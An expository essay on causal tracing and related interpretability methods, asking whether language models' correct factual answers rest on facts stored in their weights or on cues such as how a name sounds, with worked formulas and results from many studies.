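# Causal tracing of factual recall, and whether correct answers rest on stored facts

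## When a correct answer rests on a stored fact

A language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, completes many factual sentences correctly after training on enough text. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", with the completion "Sweden". A model may give this answer because it memorized the birthplace of Lindgren, a children's author, or because it learned a general tendency to connect Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

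Whether a model recalls a person's birthplace or guesses it from their name matters when the name suggests the wrong country. A model that relies on the name will say that a Norwegian-born Lindgren was born in Sweden, with no less confidence than when it is right. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that surface correlations of this kind produce confident falsehoods, which existing detection methods miss. A model can also use a name cue without having any record of the person. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), models inferred the race of American voters from their names, and their accuracy held up for people who registered after the training data ended and for invented names that appear in no voter file.

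Causal tracing is an experiment that examines a model's internal states. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and took the results as evidence that modules in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject of a sentence. If that reading is right, tracing might show whether a correct answer rests on a stored fact. That depends on several claims that people often combine when they say "the model knows", and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these models compute.

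### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then revises the vectors in a series of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Meng and colleagues write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and each layer adds two contributions to the state before it:

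$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP module (for "multilayer perceptron"), the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each token separately. Its input, $u$ for short, is the sum of the token's previous hidden state and the attention term, and its output is:

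$$m_i^{(l)} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\gamma(u))$$

The module normalizes its input ($\gamma$), multiplies it by a matrix ($W_1$), applies a simple nonlinear function ($\sigma$) to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix ($W_2$) to produce a vector of the original size. Each layer has its own pair of matrices. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the prompt's final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model's answer is "Sweden" if that token has the highest probability.

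The matrices are part of the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes its hidden states anew in each run. A memorized birthplace must therefore be stored in the weights, and it can affect an answer only through the hidden states.

Attention in these models draws only on the current token and earlier ones. In the Lindgren prompt, the hidden state at the last subject token (the end of "Lindgren") therefore contains nothing about the later words "was born in". Anything the model retrieves at that position is about Lindgren in general, and some further step has to select the birthplace and bring it to the end of the prompt.

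### What counts as getting a fact right

Researchers usually write a fact as a tuple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They give the model the subject and relation in a prompt and test whether it supplies the object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the LAMA probe this way by turning facts from Wikidata and other collections into fill-in-the-blank sentences. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, to test changes to a model's weights. Each record pairs the true object with a false one and includes rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects, so that researchers can distinguish a changed fact from a change in wording.

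Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank correctly. People do use "know" in this undemanding way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) discusses a "lightweight" sense in which the number of students who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria is just the number who answer "Vienna". The definition works well enough for a rough count of what can be got out of a model. But *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a longer paraphrase of the same sentence with Hamburg. The definition also doesn't distinguish between the two routes to "Sweden".

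On a well-known philosophical analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes two cases that meet all three conditions but are not knowledge. The term "Gettier case" usually means a justified belief that is true only by luck. In a simple example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that has stopped at 8:14, though she has every reason to trust it. She happens to look at exactly 8:14, so her belief about the time is true, but the clock would have shown 8:14 whenever she looked.

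A model that relies on the sound of the name is in a similar position. Its answer, "Sweden", is correct for Lindgren, but it would give the same answer if Lindgren came from another country. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a related comparison between Gettier's cases and models that take the correct action but explain it wrongly.

The comparison to a broken clock is imperfect. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, asks what a user can learn from a model that detects Covid partly by the empty space above a patient's shoulders. He observes that looking at clocks is a good method that fails in this case because one clock is broken, whereas a model that relies on the wrong feature uses a method that itself depends on luck. He finds a closer match in beliefs based only on statistics, such as concluding that a certain company's bus caused a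 crash because the company runs 80% of the buses in town. That also seems the better comparison for guesses based on names. Most people with Swedish-sounding names may well come from Sweden, but that statistic is not a fact about Lindgren in particular.

Both comparisons also assume that the concepts of belief and justification apply to a model or its user. Fierro and colleagues propose that a model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. There is much less agreement on what would count as justification. Philosophers have proposed further conditions on knowledge, for instance that the fact must cause the belief, or that the belief could not easily have been false. All of these proposals depend on some account of how the answer came about.

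### Encoded, carried, used, relied on

At least four claims can hide behind "the model answered correctly because it had stored the fact":

- The weights encode the fact.
- A hidden state carries the fact during a particular run.
- The model uses that state in producing the answer.
- The answer rests on the fact, meaning that the fact's being in the weights is what produced the answer.

Each can hold without the next, as an invented example shows. Suppose a novelist named Elin Sandmark comes from Sweden, a model's training text mentioned this, and the model completes "Elin Sandmark was born in" with "Sweden".

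The weights might encode her birthplace even though no state carries it in this run. Perhaps the model retrieves the fact only when the prompt also names her best-known novel. Given her name alone, it might retrieve nothing about her and answer "Sweden" because of how "Sandmark" sounds. Models do sometimes fail to retrieve facts they store. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one when it first reasoned in writing and listed the kings. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put related facts from that list into the prompt, leaving out any that gave the answer away. The model again answered correctly. A dummy text that allowed the same amount of computation did not help. Nothing in the prompt supplied the name, so it must have been in the weights.

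In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of gap on a larger scale. They gave three open models about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as the name of a person's spouse or a book's author. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Because the classifier uses runs in which the candidate answer is already in the text, the finding is good evidence about what the weights encode, but much weaker evidence that any state carried the answer while the model was trying to produce it.

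Suppose that the middle layers retrieve Sandmark's birthplace and the state at the end of her name carries it, but no later layer uses it. The answer still comes from the sound of the name. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check this by hand. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and its three internal units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the middle unit. A probe, a classifier trained to read information from a network's states, would recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit could take any value without changing the output.

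Real models can also contain information they don't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe on its final hidden states could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted the directions that let the probe do this, and BERT's word predictions got no worse (94.0% correct before, 94.2% after). Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it to 56%. They suggest that BERT may have used the phrase information in an earlier layer, but it was not using it where the probe found it. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of a representation. Under Harding's "use criterion", discussed in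 *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if the system uses the information in performing its task.

The last gap, and the easiest to overlook, is that a model can use a state that carries a stored fact without using the fact itself. Suppose the state at the end of "Sandmark" carries both her birthplace and the information that her name sounds Swedish, but later layers use only the sound. If an experimenter wiped out the state, the model would lose the answer, and restoring the state would bring it back. But if the experimenter changed only the stored birthplace, to Norway, the model would still answer "Sweden", so its answer does not rest on the stored fact.

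### The argument in steps

With these claims apart, the case for saying that correct answers come from stored facts looks like this:

1. Causal tracing finds states that mediate correct answers.
2. What those states carry is a stored fact about the subject.
3. An answer mediated by a stored fact rests on it.
4. So correct answers generally rest on stored facts.

This is a reconstruction, and no single paper sets it out in full. Meng and colleagues argue for something close to the first two steps. They propose that middle-layer MLP modules take an encoding of the subject as input and output memorized properties of that subject. Saynova and colleagues object that earlier tracing studies looked only at correct predictions and assumed that the model had recalled a fact in each, which is close to assuming step 4.

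Premise 1 is a causal claim. A state mediates an answer if the subject's influence on the answer passes through that state, and testing this requires an intervention. Causal tracing corrupts the subject in the prompt, restores one state from an uncorrupted run, and measures how much the correct answer recovers. Probes cannot test mediation because they read states without changing them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) cites this limitation as the reason research on factual recall turned from probing to causal methods.

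Premise 2 concerns what a state contains, which interventions on states cannot establish alone, since they can show that a state affects an answer without showing what is in it. One test compares prompts about well-documented people with prompts about invented ones, about whom the weights cannot hold any fact. Saynova and colleagues built datasets for this purpose that separate exact fact recall from heuristic recall, guesswork and ordinary text prediction. A second test edits the weights at the location that tracing identifies and checks whether the target fact changes while related facts stay the same. Errors provide a third kind of evidence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares the internal processing behind true answers with that behind false answers caused by a strong but misleading association with the subject.

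Premise 3 can fail, even though it sounds like a matter of definition. Suppose the later layers in the Sandmark case draw on both the birthplace and the sound of the name, and either is enough to produce "Sweden". The stored fact then contributes to the answer, but the answer would have been the same without it. Researchers can detect this by removing the fact while keeping the name, or the other way round. Measurement alone can't settle whether the answer still rests on the fact.

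The conclusion is about correct answers generally, so it may not follow even if the premises hold for every answer that anyone has traced, because those answers might be a poor sample. One relevant measure is how many correct answers in the usual datasets a model could have produced from a name or a turn of phrase alone. The choice of models also matters, because the main tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues and by Saynova and colleagues used models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. High scores on factual questions cannot make up for this limited evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even broad success leaves open whether a model relies on a principled mechanism or on a large collection of shallow heuristics.

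## Causal tracing and what it measures

GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues studied most closely, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 480 hidden states. The answer might depend on any of them, and causal tracing measures how much each one contributes to the answer. It adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The method can estimate, for example, how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lower blood pressure. In causal tracing, the cause is the subject of the prompt, the effect is the probability of the right answer, and each hidden state is a possible intermediate variable.

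### Three runs of the same prompt

The experimenter runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the experimenter records every hidden state.

In the corrupted run, the model receives the same prompt, but the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer processes them. The noise comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, which is usually enough to hide what the subject is. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the model is still likely to predict a city, but usually the wrong one.

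The last run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter replaces the hidden state at a single token and layer with the one from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from one clean state and many corrupted ones. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored state carried something that helps the model produce that answer.

Two differences between these runs summarize the experiment. Write $\mathbb{P}[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability when the experimenter restores the state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The total effect (TE) is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect (IE) is what one restored state wins back:

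$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trace the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. Suppose restoring some state raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.601. That state's indirect effect is then 0.600. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect. This ratio is 0 if restoring the state changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean-run probability; here it is 0.600/0.922, or about 0.65.

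Repeating the last run for every token and layer produces a grid of indirect effects for one prompt. Averaging these grids over many prompts shows where in the network restoration tends to work.

### The results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

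The states with large indirect effects fell into two groups. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because restoring the very last state restores the original output completely. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the end of the prompt. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the drop caused by the noise.

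The best layer varied between facts. When the researchers chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5%, about 11 points above the corrupted level.

A hidden state is a running total of what attention and the MLP modules have added so far, so these numbers do not separate their effects. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of one kind of module instead of whole states. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference. They concluded that the important information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in ten layers centered on layer 32 raised the average probability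 to 16.5%.

A further experiment tested whether recall depends on what the MLP modules compute at the last subject token. When a clean state is restored at a low layer, its information may simply pass upward to the layers that use it, or the MLP modules above may take it as input and produce something useful from it. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so that the clean state could not change those outputs.

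With the MLP modules frozen, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in the higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. A natural reading is that the low-layer states identify the subject but don't yet contain the information needed for the answer, that the middle MLP modules add it, and that the higher states already include it. In GPT-2 XL, the change happens around layer 18.

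### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis, which places the recall of a fact in the MLP modules, at a range of middle layers, and at the last token of the subject. Under this hypothesis, the hidden state at the end of "Needle" encodes which landmark the Space Needle prompt is about. Each middle-layer MLP module takes this encoding as input and adds properties of the landmark that the model memorized in training, including its location. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the final token, where the model predicts "Seattle".

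They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. This conjecture is about weights, which causal tracing does not change, and they tested it separately by rewriting the weights of a single MLP module.

The researchers saw the same overall pattern when they traced other models, from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In GPT-NeoX and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, however, attention in the first layers also had a noticeable effect at the last subject token. The researchers suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in those two models.

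### What a restored answer shows

Restoring a state is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, and causal tracing uses only the first test.

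They illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Tracing would then miss A and B, though the model needs both. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either A or B restores the answer, so tracing flags both, though removing just one would not change the model's output.

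The second arrangement matches the Sandmark case in which either the stored birthplace or the sound of the name is enough for the model to answer "Sweden". Restoring a state that carries either one would produce a large indirect effect, and tracing would not show that the model could give the same answer without the stored fact.

A large effect also does not mean that the restored layer performed the relevant computation. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a clean state at one layer already reflects clean computation in all the layers below it. Restoring that state therefore brings back their results too, which is why the freezing experiment adds so much to the basic trace. It comes closer to testing necessity because it shows that restored low-layer states depend on the MLP modules for their effect, although it still takes place within a corrupted run.

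Tests of necessity can greatly understate how much a component contributes in normal runs, because some models have backup components that take over when an experimenter removes the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

A trace can only find components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda show how much depends on choosing that difference well. For example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" helps to locate what the model does with the landmark, while replacing it with an Italian version of the sentence helps to locate how the model represents the language. Gaussian noise on the subject hides who Astrid Lindgren was, but also that her name sounds Swedish and perhaps that she is a person at all. Restoring a clean state can bring all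 of this back, so a state can have a high indirect effect whether it carries her birthplace or only the sound of her name. To separate the two, an experimenter could replace her with someone born elsewhere whose name sounds just as Swedish.

The same ambiguity affects the step from activations to weights. The freezing experiment is good evidence that the MLP modules turn an encoding of the subject into something that favors the right answer, and they can do this only because of what their weights contain. But tracing would not distinguish a module that stored Lindgren's birthplace from one that had learned to associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden, because both would turn a clean encoding of "Lindgren" into something that favors "Sweden".

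### Individual facts

The hypothesis describes an average, and Meng and colleagues published several exceptions. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name, and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". These cases require only a small amendment to the hypothesis, since the first word of each name already identifies the company.

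Two of their other examples are harder to explain as recall of a stored fact. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame", which is a clue to the place but gives little information about this particular woman. In another case, no group of MLP outputs within the subject's name had a decisive effect, and the model seemed to guess that a musician played the piano because the prompt contained the word "performing". Both examples were collected as facts that the model "knows", but the collection procedure required only that it name the correct object.

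Hase and colleagues examined the spread more systematically, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. The average tracing effect was largest in early and middle layers, which is why popular editing methods had targeted layers 4 to 9. But for a substantial share of the facts, the effect peaked outside that range, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, that the division between early MLP modules and late attention is unstable. They report that many traces of single facts do not show it. In one trace that Meng and colleagues had published as a typical example, MLP modules had an effect at both sites. When Niu and colleagues recomputed the averages, the division reappeared, but MLP modules also had a weaker but visible effect at the end of the prompt.

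The pattern mostly disappeared in traces of grammatical choices, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effect at around layer 25. These results weaken the hypothesis less than the individual traces do, because the hypothesis was only about facts. They even support it in one respect, because if tracing produced an early MLP site for every kind of prompt, the site might be a product of the method. The variation between facts matters more here, because it means the average can't show whether a particular answer rests on a stored fact. Finding out would require tracing that answer.

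### Noise, metric and window

Causal tracing also involves several choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied three of them in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* to see whether the results would change.

The results depended heavily on how the subject was corrupted. One method added noise to the subject, and the other replaced it with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear MLP peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but replacement produced no salient peak there. Across different settings, the highest effect under noise was two to five times the highest under replacement.

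They suspect that noise creates internal states unlike those produced in training, causing some of the model's mechanisms to fail. Their evidence is tentative and comes from a different task in a smaller model, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head (a unit within an attention layer) normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. Under noise, it stopped doing this and appeared to harm the model's performance.

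The gap may also have a less troubling cause. When the experimenter swaps in the Colosseum, the rest of the network contains coherent evidence for "Rome", which one restored state has to outweigh. Noise may leave no strong rival answer, so both measurements could be right about the same network. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated, and they note that replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. Their factual sample was also small, and GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of it correctly, whereas Meng and colleagues had traced only correct completions. But Zhang and Nanda used the same prompts for both methods, so this difference in accuracy cannot explain why the peak shrank.

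Meng and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and noise from a uniform distribution, and found smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Corrupting an extra token after the subject also left the pattern largely intact. But all of these tests still used noise, and they couldn't make it much weaker, because at a third of the usual strength the corrupted run hardly differed from the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda report that even slightly weaker noise than the original can let the model recover the right answer, and they recommend replacing the subject instead of adding noise.

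The metric matters less for the factual results, though it can hide things. Probability is a poor measure of harmful components, because it cannot fall below zero. In the Space Needle trace, the corrupted probability of "Seattle" was 0.001, so a restored state that worked strongly against the right answer could lower it by no more than that. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which compares the raw scores that the model gives to the right answer and to a wrong one before it converts them into probabilities:

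$$\text{LD}(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

Here $r$ is the answer to the original prompt ("Paris") and $r'$ the answer to the altered one ("Rome"). Raw scores have no lower bound, so components that hurt performance show up clearly. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak was much weaker with replacement than with noise on both metrics.

The last choice is how many layers to restore together. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of neighboring MLP layers gave a sharper peak than restoring the layers one by one and adding up the effects. This fits the view that the layers work together, but using a window also limits how precisely the effect can be localized. A window of ten covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers and more than a third of GPT-J's 28 layers. The original experiment found a broad region in which MLP outputs jointly matter, and no single layer in it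 accounts for the effect.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it, and that several redundant circuits may produce the same behavior. It recommends combining restoration with ablation (removing or overwriting a component in a normal run), controls that patch unrelated states, and tests on new examples.

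### Other kinds of model

Most of this work is on models that generate text from left to right. Three studies from 2026 traced facts in other kinds of models. All three added noise to the subject, so their results do not settle the dispute about replacement.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using text on both sides. These models help test why the last subject token matters. One explanation is that, in a left-to-right model, it is the first token that can attend to the whole name. That explanation doesn't apply to masked diffusion models, where every token of the name can attend to all the others.

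The early MLP site still appeared at the last subject token. Park and Jo compared LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3. They also compared Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, with Qwen2.5. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, and differences in confidence did not explain this. The table gives the peak share of the lost probability that restoration recovered, for facts to which the models gave similar clean probabilities.

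| Clean probability of the right answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Across all confidence levels, the peak in LLaDA was 18% to 57% as high as in LLaMA-3, and the peak in Dream was 41% to 72% as high as in Qwen2.5. In three more pairs of models, the effect was again strongest at the last subject token in five of the six models. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, in which the effect was strongest at the first subject token.

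Park and Jo also ran a necessity test, which the original tracing experiment lacked. In otherwise normal runs of LLaDA and Dream, they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. It fell most at largely the same layers where restoration had helped most, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. This is the best evidence that the early site matters in uncorrupted runs too, at least in these two models. But zero is itself an unnatural value for an MLP output, and zeroing an output removes whatever it contains, whether that is a stored fact or a cue from the name.

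*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) traced 754 prompts in SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and audio. With written prompts, the traces were nearly identical to those of the original text model. With spoken prompts, the effects were far weaker and more diffuse, although a faint signal remained around the subject. The study used only facts that the model could answer, at least approximately, in the form of input being tested.

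They could not determine the cause. The audio was synthetic, and an automatic transcription of the prompts got 19% of the words wrong, partly because proper names are hard to transcribe. They also had to estimate which stretch of audio contained the subject before adding noise to it. If the difference is real, it shows that a trace is not a map of the weights. The model uses the same weights for text and speech, so a weak trace for speech cannot mean that the facts are missing from the model.

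Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP layer into many modules, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether the effect of a whole layer comes from one expert or from several together. They used half of their 256 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice. They measured effects as changes in the difference between the logits of the true object and a false one.

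In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring the output of layer 44 improved the difference by 0.901. Restoring one expert in that layer from the matching clean run improved it by 0.463, or 51.4% of the layer's improvement. Restoring the same expert from a run about another fact reduced the difference by 0.032, so the expert's contribution was specific to the fact being tested. However, restoring this expert never made the right answer the most likely one. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, the selected expert did worse than other active experts in its layer, and the effect depended on the pair.

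These experiments restored outputs only at the final position of the prompt, so they do not test whether mixture-of-experts models have an early site at the subject. They add to the finding by Niu and colleagues that MLP modules can also matter at the end of the prompt, where the original account gave the main role to attention. Lu and colleagues state that the effects they measured do not identify where knowledge is stored.

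## How facts are stored in the weights and read out

Training adjusts all of a language model's weights, a little at a time, to improve its predictions of the next token. The model has no record of the Space Needle's location like the one in a database, which an engineer can look up, change or delete without touching any other record.

In a weak sense, a model stores a fact if its weights lead it from the subject and relation to the object, and would not do so without training text about that subject. This definition doesn't specify how the weights do it. The fact might depend on a few weights that do little else, or on millions that are also used for other facts. It might also not be stored as a unit. One part of the network could link the Space Needle with Seattle, and another could link "is in the city of" with a list of cities, so that the full tuple (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle)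 exists only when the model combines the two. Causal tracing cannot distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't change the weights.

### MLP modules as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the two matrices of an MLP module as a memory. Leaving out normalization, they write the module's output for an input $x$ as:

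$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the second is a value. For each key, the module multiplies the input by the key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The function $f$ (here ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) converts each sum into a coefficient. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

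As an invented example of the arithmetic, let $x = (2, 1, 0)$ be the input at the end of "Astrid Lindgren", and suppose that the three entries of each value raise the scores of the words "Sweden", "Norway" and "books", respectively.

| Key | Match with $x$ | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 3) |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
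| (−1, 0, 2) | −2 | 0 | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Total | | | | (4, 2, 3) |

The module raises "Sweden" most, then "books", then "Norway". But the formula is true of any module with this shape, whatever it has learned, so calling the module a memory explains little until someone shows what the keys match. The numbers in the example would be the same whether the first key matched only Astrid Lindgren or every name ending in "-gren".

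To find out what real keys match, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and retrieved the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, patterns more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

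The values matched the keys only loosely. In layers 1 to 10, the word that a value raised most was almost never the word that followed its key's best-matching passage. In the upper layers, the two words matched in up to 3.5% of cases, which is a small share but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in every layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer's total output raised most was not the top word of any single memory in that layer.

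An MLP module is therefore not a table with one answer per row. The example patterns that the study lists are types of text that make certain continuations likely, not facts about particular subjects. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories favorably with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split hidden states into understandable features. But an interpretable memory may still hold a pattern of wording rather than a fact.

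### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for individual facts among these memories. They use "neuron" for the coefficient of one key-value pair, and they looked for the neurons in BERT that help it fill the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They gave each neuron an attribution score:

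$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value for the prompt, and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the neuron to a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. The integral adds up the changes in this probability as the neuron rises from zero to its normal value. Because the formula varies only one neuron, the score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would drop if the experimenter set that neuron to zero and changed nothing else. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

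Dai and colleagues used about nine phrasings of each fact, because a single prompt would also pick out neurons that respond to its wording. They kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five.

Interventions gave better evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, leaving about 70% of it intact, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Either change changed the probability by less than 2% when applied to neurons chosen only because they were very active.

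Facts also share neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, nearly a third of each fact's neurons, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. The neurons shared by facts with the same relation are probably tied to that relation, or to the type of answer it calls for, and not to the individual subject.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. The search again led to a few neurons in the top layers. It found the same neuron for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those", and another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". By their measures, grammatical number is about as localized in BERT as facts are.

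When Niu and colleagues silenced the plural neuron, words such as "both" and "several" became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. "Scattered" also became less likely, though it is only more common with plural nouns and can grammatically modify a singular one ("scattered rioting"). They conclude that MLP modules store "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns are not knowledge. They add that the neurons have limited influence on the model's final output, since suppressing them overturned at most 5.2% of its grammatical choices.

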